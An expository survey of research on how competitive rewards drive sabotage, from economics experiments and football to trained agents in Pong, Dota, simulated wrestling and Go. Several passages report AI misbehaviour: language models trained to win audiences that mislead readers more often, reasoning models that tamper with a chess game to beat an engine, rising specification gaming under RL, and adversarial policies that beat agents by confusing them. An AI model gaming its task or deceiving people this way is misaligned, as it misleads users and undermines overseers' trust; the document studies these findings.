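Effort and sabotage both rose with the gap, as Lazear's model predicts, but less steeply. Widening the gap by 100 points raised effort by 11 instead of the predicted 29, and sabotage by 4 instead of 8. Sabotage cancelled most of the extra effort. At the largest gap, each worker put in 20.9 more units of effort but lost about 16 units of output to the extra sabotage by the other two. The smallest gap produced about a third as much extra effort as the largest, but more than half as much extra sabotage. The change in output was statistically distinguishable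 from zero only at a gap of 144, where output rose, and the evidence for that gain was weak. The employers chose the gaps themselves, so groups with wide gaps may also have differed in other ways.

The number of contestants seems to matter much less. Harbring and Irlenbusch report that it had virtually no effect in their earlier experiments. The model gives the same result when luck is spread evenly over a fixed range and there is one winner's prize. An extra unit of effort then adds 1/120 to the chance of winning, whether there are two workers or ten.

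### Rating a rival's envelopes

In *Tournaments and Office Politics*, Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2007) gave 160 students a real task because choosing a number is not much like working. In groups of eight, the students spent 30 minutes printing letters, addressing envelopes by hand and stuffing them. Each student then counted the others' envelopes and rated their quality from 0 to 1. A supervisor did the same, and a hired postal worker assessed the envelopes independently.

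Under a piece rate, students earned $1 per envelope, adjusted for quality. The tournaments kept this rate and added a $25 bonus for the best producer. In one tournament, only the supervisor's assessment counted towards pay. In the other, pay and the bonus depended on the average of the assessments by the supervisor and the seven other students, so students could improve their chances by marking their rivals down.

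| Pay | Envelopes per student | Adjusted for quality by the postal worker | As assessed by the other students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piece rate | 13.7 | 11.1 | 11.7 |
| Piece rate plus bonus, supervisor decides | 14.8 | 12.3 | 11.3 |
| Piece rate plus bonus, students' ratings count | 12.3 | 9.6 | 7.6 |

This experiment comes close to directly testing a reward for own performance plus a win bonus. A student loses nothing by writing down a lower number, so any bonus makes sabotage worthwhile. When the students' ratings counted, they credited one another with about two fewer envelopes than the postal worker did. In nine cases, a student reported that a rival had produced nothing. Under the piece rate, students had no reason to mark anyone down, and on average their counts were slightly generous.

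The bonus raised production by about 8% when the supervisor decided who won it, but when the students' ratings counted, production fell below the piece-rate level. Marking an envelope down doesn't destroy it, so this drop came from students doing less work. Only 60% of them expected their colleagues to report their output correctly, and once Carpenter and colleagues accounted for this expectation, the fall in quality-adjusted output disappeared. But the researchers asked about expectations at the end of the session, so the answers may partly reflect how it had gone.

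*Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015), a survey of the economics literature, calls this loss of effort a discouragement effect. It also notes that most sabotage targets the ablest contestant, who may then decide not to compete. *Selection Efficiency in Multiple-Prize Tournaments with Sabotage* (Huang, Hsueh and Zhao, 2024) adds that sabotage in a winner-take-all contest can make contestants' chances more equal, so it is harder to tell who is best.

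### Three points for a win

Football leagues used to award two points for a win, one for a draw and none for a loss. Football's governing body, FIFA, raised the reward for a win to three points to encourage attacking play, and leagues around the world adopted the change from 1995.

The effect on a team depends on the score. If the match is level, scoring the winning goal now brings two extra points instead of one, while conceding the losing goal still means losing one point, so the team has more reason to attack. If a team leads by one goal, it now loses two points instead of one by conceding an equaliser, so it has more reason to stop the opponent by any means, including fouls. The change also meant that a match was no longer constant-sum, because the two teams' points now add up to three after a win but only two after a draw. Lazear's argument still predicts more sabotage by a team in the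 lead, because that team has more to lose.

Garicano and Palacios-Huerta's football study, also called *Sabotage in Tournaments*, compared Spanish league matches before and after the change. To control for general changes in playing style, it used the same teams' matches in another competition, where the rewards had stayed the same. Palacios-Huerta explains in *The Stones of Galileo* that shots and corner kicks increased, but so did fouls and yellow cards, a referee's warning for foul or unsporting play. The number of goals did not change.

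Del Corral, Prieto-Rodríguez and Simmons (2010), in *The Effect of Incentives on Sabotage*, objected to the seasons in that comparison because the later one was 1998/99, when a new rule made tackles from behind punishable by a red card, which sends the player off. They instead compared the last season under the old points system with the first under the new one, and counted red cards by the score at the time.

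| Red cards per match | 1994/95, two points for a win | 1995/96, three points for a win |
|---|---|---|
| Team that was losing | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Team that was level | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Team that was winning | 0.07 | 0.13 |

The red-card rate for winning teams nearly doubled, which fits the fact that they had more to lose by giving up a lead. After controlling for factors such as the teams, the referee and the stage of the match, del Corral and colleagues still found an increase for winning teams and a decrease for losing ones, with no significant change overall. But the study compares only two seasons, without a control competition, and the counts are small, with red cards for winning teams rising from about 27 to about 60. Red cards also record only the offences that referees notice and punish.

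### What reduces sabotage, and at what cost

Narrowing the prize gap reduces sabotage but also effort. In the basic version of Harbring and Irlenbusch's experiment, sabotage averaged 11.0 and effort 37.9 in tournaments, compared with 5.7 and 24.9 under flat pay. Output was only slightly lower under flat pay, at 13.6 instead of 16.0. Employers seem to have understood the problem, since they chose a tournament about 85% of the time when workers could not sabotage one another, compared with 59% when sabotage was possible.

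Paying workers for their own output gives them a reason to work without rewarding them for a rival's failure. In the envelope experiment, the piece rate produced 1.2 fewer quality-adjusted envelopes per student than the tournament judged by the supervisor, but 1.5 more than the tournament with students' ratings. For a group of eight, the bonus brought in about nine more envelopes for about $34 extra, or $3.67 each, compared with $1 each under the piece rate. *Does Workplace Competition Increase Labor Supply?* (2019), a field experiment, found that a large tournament prize increased work time and effort by more than 80%, but that effort was similar under a piece rate or a smaller prize. Competition may therefore achieve little more than ordinary pay for work.

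The evidence on monitoring is less encouraging. According to del Corral and colleagues, studies of North American ice hockey found that adding a referee did not reduce the number of recorded fouls. Players may still have committed fewer fouls, because the extra referee may have caught some that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. When English football made tackling from behind a red-card offence, yellow cards increased but red cards did not, which suggests that players switched to other fouls. Adding a collision penalty to a racing agent's reward carries a similar risk, because the agent can still gain from interference that the penalty doesn't cover.

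### From people to trained agents

The students held back partly for reasons that a winner-only reward doesn't include. When Harbring and Irlenbusch called the destructive choice "sabotage" in the instructions, its average level fell from 9.5 to 7.1, although the payoffs were the same. Renaming an action in a racing simulator would not change the behavior of an agent that learns only from rewards.

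Letting the students send messages to their whole group worked even better. Sabotage fell to 4.4 and effort rose from 34.3 to 43.6, as many groups settled on high, equal pay. These gains disappeared in the last round, when cooperation could no longer affect future play. A racing agent is usually in the same position at the end of every race, because its return covers a single episode and a rival's retaliation in the next race doesn't lower that return. It can learn to avoid provoking retaliation within a race, but only if its training opponents retaliate.

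Vandegrift and Yavas (2010) found that participants who faced the same competitor repeatedly chose sabotage less often than those whose competitors kept changing, but did more of it when they did sabotage.

People also sometimes harm their rivals without a financial incentive. Students in the envelope experiment marked their rivals down by about one envelope even when only the supervisor's assessment affected pay, although this result was only just significant. Harbring and Irlenbusch's workers sabotaged one another under flat pay, even though it cost them money and gained them nothing. An agent rewarded only for its own lap time does not interfere out of spite.

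## Pong, apple gathering and model cars: changing what one player's loss is worth to the other

In the economists' experiments, people's scruples and grudges could affect how they responded to a wider prize gap. With trained agents, a researcher can change one number in the payoff, keep the game the same and train again. Researchers working with Pong, an apple-gathering game and model cars changed how much one player's loss was worth to the other, or how much there was to fight over, and measured how play changed. They did not compare a winner-only reward with a per-step one, which would have tested Fieni and colleagues' claim directly.

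### Pong with a dial

In the video game Pong, two players slide paddles up and down to hit a ball back and forth, and a player who misses concedes a point. In *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015), Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues trained a separate agent to control each paddle using only the screen images. A player who conceded a point always received a reward of −1. The researchers varied the reward for scoring, ρ, across nine values from 1 down to −1.

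At ρ = 1, the game is zero-sum and a rival's miss is worth a full point. At ρ = −1, both players lose the same amount when either misses the ball, so neither gains from the other's mistake. The experiment changes what a rival's loss is worth but not when the reward arrives, which is always at the end of a rally.

As ρ falls from 1 to −1, agents have less reason to score and more reason to keep the ball in play. When a player is bound to miss soon, an agent gains ρ + 1 by scoring instead of conceding, which is 2 points at ρ = 1 and nothing at ρ = −1. Two equally good players each average (ρ − 1)/2 per finished rally, which is zero at ρ = 1 and a loss of one point at ρ = −1.

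| Reward for scoring (ρ) | Gain from scoring instead of conceding | Hits per rally | Wall bounces per hit | Frames before serving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.2 | 0.87 | 114 |
| 0.75 | 1.75 | 7.6 | 0.83 | 129 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 6.9 | 0.64 | 148 |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 4.5 | 1.11 | 276 |
| 0 | 1 | 4.3 | 0.78 | 408 |
| −0.25 | 0.75 | 5.2 | 0.60 | 449 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 6.2 | 0.38 | 433 |
| −0.75 | 0.25 | 410 | 0.02 | 592 |
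| −1 | 0 | 655 | 0.01 | 393 |

Steeply angled shots bounce off the top and bottom walls and are harder to return, so the number of wall bounces is a rough measure of aggression. Neither wall bounces nor rally length changed in proportion to the reward for scoring. Halving that reward left rallies about as long as before, and at ρ = 0, where a rival's miss brings no reward, rallies still ended after about four hits. The agents learned to keep the ball going for hundreds of hits only when a rival's miss was penalised at least three quarters as much as their own. In the steadiest of these rallies, both paddles stayed at the top edge of the screen and hit the ball straight across.

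The later journal version, *Multiagent cooperation and competition with deep reinforcement learning* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2017), explains why an agent should still try to score at ρ = 0. Scoring ends the rally before the agent can concede. When ρ is between 0 and −1, an endless rally would be best for both players, but agents that expect to miss soon do better by competing for the smaller penalty. At ρ = −0.5, the scorer receives −0.5 and the player who concedes receives −1. The agents therefore kept competing without a reward for the other's failure, because each still had to avoid conceding.

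When ρ was zero or less, no rally could earn a player anything, so the agents stopped serving. The figure of roughly 400 frames is how long the game takes to restart when the agents serve only through their built-in random actions.

The middle rows of the table should be read with some caution. They average ten games played after training, not ten separate training runs, and a smaller ρ also made the rewards smaller overall, which may have weakened learning. In the 2017 version, Tampuu and colleagues rescaled the rewards to give every version of the game an equally strong training signal. Angled shots were still common when ρ was zero or more and became rarer as ρ fell from 0 to −1.

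Pong also has no equivalent of a lap time, because a player can score only if the other misses. The experiment therefore cannot show an agent giving up interference to improve its own performance.

### Apples and a beam

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, built a game in which an agent can do well without touching its rival. Two agents move around a grid and collect apples, which grow back after a delay. Each can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a set time. An agent's return is

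return = sum over all steps t of 0.99ᵗ × (apples collected at step t)

In the apple-gathering game, the agents learned to shoot each other even though hitting a rival earns no reward. Each agent is rewarded only for the apples it collects, with no prize for winning and no reward term for the gap between the players' scores.

Leibo and colleagues varied how quickly apples grew back and how long a hit agent stayed out of the game. After 40 million steps of training, they measured how often agents fired while both were in play. Agents became highly aggressive when apples were scarce or removal was long, and less so when apples were plentiful or removal was brief. When the firing rate changed during training, it almost always rose.

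Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 20 apples grow back every 100 steps and that one agent can pick up to 20 in that time. Two peaceful agents get 10 each. Suppose also that an agent must aim for 10 steps to hit its rival, which means picking 1 apple fewer, and that a hit removes the rival for 25 steps. During those 25 steps the agent picks 5 apples instead of 2.5, so shooting is worthwhile. If 30 apples grow back instead, each peaceful agent gets 15, so the agent loses 1.5 apples by aiming and gains only 1.25 while the rival is out. Shooting is then worthwhile only if the rival stays out for more than 30 steps. At 40 apples or more, both agents already pick as many as they can, so an agent gains nothing by removing its rival.

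This limits what a racing designer can achieve with an own-time reward. In the push-or-block example, blocking only lowered the agent's reward because slowing the rival did nothing for the agent's own time. But when two cars compete for the same line through a corner, an agent may be able to take the corner faster by forcing the other car wide. If so, it has a reason to do that even though its reward ignores the other car.

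Leibo and colleagues also matched aggressive policies against peaceful ones and recorded what each earned. In most of the settings where private and joint interests conflicted, the payoffs formed a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither attacked. An agent that shoots a peaceful rival keeps removing it and gets the apples to itself. If the rival shoots back, the two take turns removing each other, and each has some time alone with the apples. The two cars that both blocked faced the same dilemma.

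Changing the agents themselves also changed how much they fought. Agents that discounted future rewards less were more aggressive, because aiming takes time and the extra apples come later. Larger neural networks also increased aggression, and Leibo and colleagues' explanation is that hitting a moving rival takes more skill than collecting apples. In a companion game where two wolves earned more by hunting together, larger networks made the agents more cooperative, so extra capacity seems to help agents learn whichever behaviour is harder. A larger store of past experience reduced aggression in the apple game, because it improved agents' dodging more than their aim.

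The effect of network size matters for interpreting clean races, such as those in the Formula 1 simulation, because an agent that doesn't interfere may have no incentive to, or it may not have learned how.

More recent work suggests that learning agents are also poor at sharing a single prize. In *The Coordination Gap* (Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues, 2026), several agents race to a jar of honey. An agent that arrives alone gets the full reward. If some but not all of the agents arrive together, each of them gets a small fixed share, and if all arrive together, nobody gets anything. The group would do best by taking turns. Simple learning agents often scored above 0.9 on a standard measure of how evenly they divided the rewards, but they took turns less well than agents that acted at random. On one of the six measures of turn-taking, they scored 20% below random play with two agents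 and 92% below it with ten. A version with memory of earlier episodes did worst with five agents, at 76% below random play, but came within 10% of it with ten.

This is evidence of poor coordination rather than of attacks. The agents have no beam, and an agent that spoils another's turn by arriving at the same time also loses most of its own reward.

### Model cars and a bonus for staying ahead

Liniger and Lygeros tested their payoffs in simulated races between two 12-centimetre cars on an 18-metre track. In their game, the leader blocks if the bonus for being ahead makes up for the progress it loses by blocking. The cars don't learn. Every 20 milliseconds, a planner lists the paths each car could take over the next half second, calculates the payoffs for each pair of paths, and picks the best pair, assuming the leader chooses first. Changing the payoffs therefore changes the driving at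 once, without any training.

A car's basic payoff is its own progress along the track in metres, with a penalty if it leaves the track. Liniger and Lygeros compared three versions:

- Only the follower has a penalty for collisions.
- Both cars have a penalty for collisions.
- Both cars have the penalty, and the car ahead at the end of the half second gets a bonus w.

In one worked example, if the leader drives straight, it covers 0.88 metres, but the follower covers 0.90 and passes. If the leader swerves across the track instead, it covers 0.85 metres and the follower only 0.81. Blocking shortens the leader's distance by 3 centimetres and the follower's by 9, so a bonus worth 3 centimetres of progress is enough to make it worthwhile.

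The block depends on the leader choosing first. If the follower is already committed to the gap, swerving into it causes a crash, so the leader does better by driving straight and letting the follower pass. A motive to interfere may therefore have no effect if the rival cannot see the block in time to back off.

For the full simulation, Liniger and Lygeros set w to 100, far more than any progress a car could make in half a second. They ran 500 races of 40 seconds, about four laps each, from starting positions up to 20 centimetres apart.

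| | Penalty for follower only | Penalty for both | Penalty for both, plus bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking moves | 113 | 857 | 414 |
| Races with an overtaking move | 106 | 309 | 220 |
| Races in which the starting leader finished ahead | 384 | 292 | 329 |
| Collision probability | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.53% |
| Average distance covered | 82.89 m | 82.49 m | 82.53 m |

The last two columns differ only in the bonus, so comparing them is close to a controlled test of rewarding a car for being ahead. The bonus halved the number of overtaking moves and raised the collision probability by about 15%. The starting leader stayed ahead in 37 more races. Yet the cars covered slightly more distance on average. Overtaking also slows cars down, as Liniger and Lygeros point out, and the time saved from fewer passes may have made up for the time lost to blocking.

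But the cars were hardest to pass in the version with no bonus, where the leader had no penalty for collisions. The leader took its own fastest line and left the follower to avoid a crash. This version had the fewest overtaking moves, the most collisions and the greatest average distance. A reward for a driver's own progress can therefore lead to obstructive driving if the other driver is responsible for avoiding contact.

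The payoff also affected who won. The two cars were identical, but one car's planner was more cautious and braked earlier for corners. The cautious car won 344 of the 500 races when only the follower had a collision penalty, 88 when both cars did, and 193 once the bonus was added.

These planners show which moves a payoff makes worthwhile, but not whether an agent would discover those moves by trial and error. Agents trained by reinforcement learning to fly drones later discovered blocking that way.

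### A dense reward that is fully competitive

OpenAI rewarded its Dota agents frequently and subtracted the other team's average reward. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) lists the full reward for OpenAI Five, the system that beat the world champions that year. Each team has five characters, called heroes. A hero gains 0.006 points for each unit of gold it collects and loses 1 point when it dies. Every hero on the team gains 6 points when the team destroys an enemy barracks and 5 when it wins.

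One item on the list rewards interference directly. A hero earns 0.15 points for a "deny", which in Dota means killing a unit on its own side so that opponents earn less from it.

After the subtraction, each hero receives:

final reward = own reward − (sum of the five opponents' rewards) ÷ 5

If a hero collects 100 gold, its team gains 0.6 points. If it instead stops an opponent from collecting 100 gold, the opponents' average falls by 0.12, so each of the five heroes on its team gains 0.12, which also adds up to 0.6. The rewards of all ten heroes always add up to zero. Berner and colleagues justify subtracting the opponents' average by the rules of the game rather than by an experiment. They reason that only one team can win, so anything that benefits one side must hurt the other.

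This reward is dense and fully competitive. That suits Dota, where hurting the other team is part of playing well, but in a race the same subtraction would reward interference on every lap.

The win bonus starts out smaller than the 6 points for a barracks, but its relative size grows during the game. Heroes become more powerful as a game goes on and collect rewards faster, so the designers multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes played. After half an hour, a barracks is worth 1.3 points, and winning is worth nearly four times as much.

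Berner and colleagues also trained a version on wins and losses alone. It learned far more slowly and played the early game less effectively, but it learned to coordinate fights later on. It reached 155 on their TrueSkill scale, compared with about 105 for a hand-written program and 254 for the version that beat the champions. This agrees with OpenAI's earlier result in the one-against-one game, where a winner-only reward worked but was inefficient.

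Within a team, the designers did the opposite and made a teammate's gain count as the hero's own. A setting called team spirit, τ, blends a hero's own reward with the team's average:

hero's reward = (1 − τ) × own reward + τ × team average

At τ = 0, a hero earns nothing from a teammate's success and has a reason to grab gold that a teammate could use better. At τ = 1, a hero's reward is the same whichever of them collects the gold. The designers wanted τ = 1 in the end but started lower, because early in training a hero learns basic skills faster from a reward that reflects its own actions.

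Designers can also choose how much a rival's loss counts instead of subtracting it in full. Wang, Wan and colleagues (2019), in *Competitive Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Counterfactual Thinking*, give each of N agents the reward

(1 − α) × own reward − α × (average reward of the other agents)

If all the agents use this formula, their rewards add up to (1 − 2α) times the original total. At α = 0, each agent's reward depends only on its own results. At α = 0.5, the game is zero-sum however many agents take part. Above 0.5, a fall in the rivals' average is worth more to an agent than an equal gain of its own. (Wang and colleagues describe a weight above 0.5 as making agents care more about their own rewards, but their formula implies the reverse.)

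### Winning an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models on a winner-only reward in a setting where a competitor cannot interfere. A model wrote two versions of a sales pitch, an election message or a social media post. Twenty simulated readers, each with a different persona, chose the version they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model to write more like the version the majority chose and discarded the other. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the readers' comments.

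El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, and tested them on new products, candidates and news stories. A further model checked the messages for harmful content. These are the results for text feedback:

| Task and model | Win rate against the untrained model | False or misleading messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
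| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The models won more often and, in most cases, misled their readers more often, even though they were instructed to be truthful. One pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material. One post raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. The models also used more populist rhetoric and encouraged unsafe behaviour more often. The gains in persuasion carried over to people, who preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons.

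The harm fell on the audience rather than the rival. Neither model could change the other's message, so a model could win only by making its own more attractive. But the reward didn't depend on whether the message was true, so a model could gain by misleading readers with a false claim. A reward based on a racing agent's own time has a similar gap if the agent can go faster by putting marshals or spectators at risk.

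Winning and misleading did not always increase together. Llama's social media posts won more often but contained fewer false claims, while Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but won barely more often. El and Zou compared their trained models only with untrained ones, so the results do not show how much of the harm came from competition. A model rewarded for each reader's rating of a single pitch, with no competitor, could also learn to invent a silicone case.

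## Wrestling, chess and battle games: winning because the rival fails

El and Zou's language models could not change each other's messages. Wrestlers, by contrast, can interfere with each other directly, and a wrestler wins only when its rival falls or leaves the ring. The reward for winning is the same whether the agent threw its rival or the rival tripped on its own, so training reinforces whichever comes more easily. Some agents trained this way have learned to confuse their opponents, and others to sit still and wait for a mistake.

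### Simulated wrestlers, kickers and blockers

In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of simulated robots to play four games against each other. Some robots had a human-like body and others were four-legged "ants".

| Game | How to win | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal | Reach the opposite side before the other robot, which is running the other way | Winner +1,000, loser −1,000; −1,000 each if neither arrives |
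| You Shall Not Pass | The runner must cross a line and the blocker must stop it | Winner +1,000, loser −1,000; a successful blocker gets 0 if it isn't standing at the end |
| Sumo | Knock the other robot down or push it out of the ring | Winner +1,000, loser −1,000; −1,000 each for a draw |
| Kick and Defend | The kicker must score and the defender must prevent it | Winner +1,000, loser −1,000; a successful defender gets 500 more for touching the ball and 500 for still standing |

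In the last three games, the task is to obstruct the opponent, so a blocker that raises an arm to stop a runner is not evidence of a flaw in the reward. Run to Goal is a race that a robot can win just by running, but the ants still learned to block their rivals and topple them with their legs. The humanoids mostly avoided each other and ran, though they occasionally collided.

Both kinds of robot had the same reward for winning, so the reward alone didn't determine whether they interfered. Balance is one plausible reason for the difference, since a two-legged robot that rams its rival may well fall over too. The ants show that a reward for winning can produce interference even in a race, which can be won without it. But Bansal and colleagues trained no ants purely for speed, so we can't tell how much of the blocking and toppling came from the reward.

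### A step reward that fades away

A robot that can't yet stand almost never wins by accident, so at first it learns nothing from a reward for winning. Bansal and colleagues therefore began training with a step reward and faded it out. On each step t, the agent received

rₜ = αₜ × sₜ, plus (1 − αₜ) × R on the last step

where sₜ is the step reward, R is the reward for the result, and α is a weight that falls in a straight line to 0. At α = 0.25, each step reward counts for a quarter of its full value and a win is worth 750 points. The fade took 500 rounds of training, or 1,000 in Kick and Defend, which was typically 10–15% of the total. After that, only the result counted, apart from the defender's two extras.

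A runner's step reward depended mainly on its own performance. It included forward speed, a bonus for standing and a penalty for distance from the goal. The blocker in You Shall Not Pass also earned more the further the runner was from the goal, so it was rewarded at every step for interfering, from the start.

Fieni and colleagues also trained their Formula 1 agents to perform well alone first, but they rejected the kind of reward used at the end of this sequence.

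To test the effect of fading out the step reward, Bansal and colleagues also trained agents that received it in full throughout, along with the reward for the result. The agents whose step reward had faded clearly beat them in both Sumo and Kick and Defend. In Sumo, the agents with the full step reward just stood up and moved towards the centre of the ring. In Kick and Defend, the defender learned to stand but not to defend, and the kicker carried the ball towards the goal instead of kicking it.

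The standing bonus helps explain the reluctant wrestlers. A humanoid earns 5 points for each step it spends upright, and the discount factor is 0.995 per step. Suppose that two wrestlers can either settle the bout at step 100 or keep apart until a draw at step 500, and ignore the smaller reward terms. These are the values of each outcome at the start of the bout:

| Outcome | Result only | Result plus standing bonus |
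|---|---|---|
| Win at step 100 | 606 | 1,000 |
| Loss at step 100 | −606 | −212 |
| Draw at step 500 | −82 | 837 |
| Chance of winning needed to make fighting worthwhile | 43% | 87% |

The bonus depends only on the agent's own performance, so it removes most of the motive to attack. A designer might want that in a race, but here it led to agents that did not wrestle.

The agents still needed the step reward at the beginning, because without it they could not reach a first win. They kept the skills they had learned from it after it faded. In a test with simulated gusts of wind and no opponent, a Sumo agent stayed up for an average of 372 steps at the weakest force, compared with 179 for an agent that had only learned to walk.

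Fieni and colleagues claim that a pure winner reward destabilises training. In these experiments, Bansal and colleagues saw instability when each agent always trained against its rival's latest version. One agent got ahead early and the other never recovered. They fixed this without changing the reward, by picking opponents at random from older versions. In humanoid Sumo, agents that had trained only against the latest version won 25% of their games against agents trained in other ways, while agents that drew opponents from the more recent half of training won 63%.

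### Making the opponent malfunction

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) froze the policies of the trained robots from these games and trained a new opponent, called the adversary, against each one. The adversary received a positive reward at the end of each game for winning and a negative one for losing or drawing. It trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the training its victim had received.

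In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary won 86% of its games as the blocker, compared with 47% for the usual blocker. The adversary never stood up; it lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without touching it. A blocker that lay limp or moved at random won less than 1% of its games, so unusual behavior alone was not enough to make the runner fall.

Gleave and colleagues then prevented the runner from seeing its opponent, by always showing it a blocker in a typical starting position.

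| Games won by the blocker | Usual blocker | Adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Runner sees the blocker | 47% | 86% |
| Runner can't see the blocker | 78% | 1% |

The runner did worse against the usual blocker without this information, as expected, but it won almost every game against the adversary. The adversary had therefore been winning by interfering with the runner's decisions through what the runner saw.

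The scoring rules let an agent win because its rival failed. The original reward gave a blocker nothing if it finished on the ground, but Gleave and colleagues counted a win for the blocker whenever the runner failed to reach the finish line. In Sumo, a wrestler that fell before its opponent touched it originally caused a draw, and both sides lost 1,000 points. They gave the win to the opponent instead. The adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring, and one victim fell over in 88% of bouts while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the adversary won 62% and 45% of bouts, less than the best of the usual opponents did.

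Unlike rivals in self-play, the victims in these experiments couldn't adapt. When Gleave and colleagues trained the runner further against the adversary, the adversary's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. But new adversaries trained against the improved runner won at least as often as the first one had. They used a different form of interference, lying on the ground and tripping the runner.

No one trained an adversary on a different reward for comparison, and it is hard to think of a suitable one because a blocker's only task is to stop the runner. The experiments do show that learning to confuse a rival can be much easier than learning to play well.

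Later work has found similar weaknesses in much stronger players. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained adversaries that won more than 97% of their games against KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human. The adversaries won by luring KataGo into serious blunders, not by playing Go well. The weakness remained after KataGo had trained against the attack. In *FightLadder*, a platform for fighting games, Li, Ding and colleagues (2024) tested *Street Fighter* agents from six training methods. New opponents trained against the frozen agents had average win rates of 88% to 100%.

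*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) shows that in games that aren't zero-sum, an adversary whose only goal is to lower the victim's score may choose moves that are bad for both players, which the paper calls self-sabotage. The victim learns nothing from these moves, because it may have no good reply to them. In a race, such an adversary would wreck both cars if that lowered the victim's score. A winner-only reward doesn't encourage interference this extreme, since the agent still has to finish ahead.

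Language models can also win without playing well. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025), Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues instructed models to beat a chess engine and found that some altered the game instead of playing it. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 often did this by default, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did it only after being told that normal play wouldn't work. One model wrote that its task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly" (quoted in Schneier on Security, *More Research Showing AI Breaking the Rules*, 2025). The researchers prompted these models to win but did not train them on that game, so the finding is not direct evidence about rewards for winning, though earlier training may have contributed to the behavior. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) compared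 four pairs of models on eight other tasks and found that reinforcement learning for reasoning raised the rate of specification gaming by 32% to 170%.

### Waiting for the rival to blow itself up

In Pommerman, a game based on *Bomberman*, players move around a board and place bombs that explode ten steps later. A game lasts up to 800 steps, and players get no reward until it ends, when they receive +1 for winning or −1 for losing. RBC Borealis, a Canadian research institute that entered the game's 2018 team competition, described two ways in which agents learn to be passive under this reward.

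First, untrained agents often blow themselves up. *Safer Deep RL with Shallow MCTS* (2019) estimated that an agent acting at random has about a 40% chance of dying from each bomb it places. At that rate, it has a 22% chance (0.6³) of surviving three bombs and an 8% chance of surviving five. The agent therefore comes to associate bombs with losing and may learn to stop placing them before it discovers that they can also win games.

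Opponents also blow themselves up, and an agent that was hiding in a corner when this happened still receives +1, so training reinforces hiding. RBC Borealis also trained agents against SimpleAgent, a scripted opponent that comes with the game, and one of them learned to cause such accidents. When SimpleAgent placed a bomb and tried to step away, the agent moved towards the same square at the same moment, and the game's rules sent both players back to where they had been. The agent repeated this until the bomb killed SimpleAgent.

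The agent had learned to win without placing a bomb, by blocking its rival's escape. This worked well against SimpleAgent but left the agent an easy target for other opponents. RBC Borealis's competition team solved the problem by training against players that never placed bombs. These players couldn't kill themselves, so the agents had to kill them to win. The team came second among the learning agents and fifth overall.

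Passive play was still a decent strategy, though. A second entry, based on a SimpleAgent that placed no bombs, came seventh out of 25. An agent can also wait more when its rival will come to it. The agent in *Accelerating Training in Pommerman with Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explored less against opponents that could reach it, but hunted down those that couldn't leave their own corner.

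Some designers use the reward to discourage waiting. *Multi-Agent Training for Pommerman* (2024) gives an agent +1 for each enemy that dies, −1 for its own death and −1 for a tie, plus 0.005 for placing a bomb. Letting time run out therefore brings the same penalty as dying. The agent presumably still benefits when an enemy makes a fatal mistake, so it can still gain by waiting for one.

### Giving away points in Go

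A winner-only reward also gives an agent no reason to play well once it is sure to win, much as racing drones can slow down after a rival crashes. AlphaZero, which learned Go, chess and shogi through self-play, received the same reward for winning a game of Go by half a point as by fifty. Schmidt, Moran and colleagues (2020) explain in *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* that such programs often make clearly inferior moves when ahead. This is usually harmless, but occasionally the program loses its lead and then the game.

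An alternative is to reward the margin of victory. The Go program KataGo receives more reward for larger wins, on a curve its designer tuned by hand. Another Go program, SAI, gives the losing side bonus points during training, so the leader has to extend its real lead to stay ahead.

A reward for the margin has to set a value on each point. Suppose that the winner gets 1 + γm, where m is the margin and γ is the value of a point, and the loser gets the negative of that. An agent can play safely, with a 95% chance of winning by 1 point, or take a risk, with a 90% chance of winning by 20. In either case, it otherwise loses by 1. The expected rewards are

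safe: 0.95(1 + γ) − 0.05(1 + γ) = 0.9 + 0.9γ

risky: 0.90(1 + 20γ) − 0.10(1 + γ) = 0.8 + 17.9γ

The risky move is better once γ is above about 0.006. So even if a point is worth only a hundredth of a win, the agent will give up five wins in every hundred games for larger margins.

To avoid choosing γ, Schmidt and colleagues rank the outcomes. If an outcome is better than 70% of those in recent training games, the agent receives 0.7. But a narrow win may rank only slightly above a narrow loss, so they also tried adding a reward for winning, which again requires the designer to choose a number.

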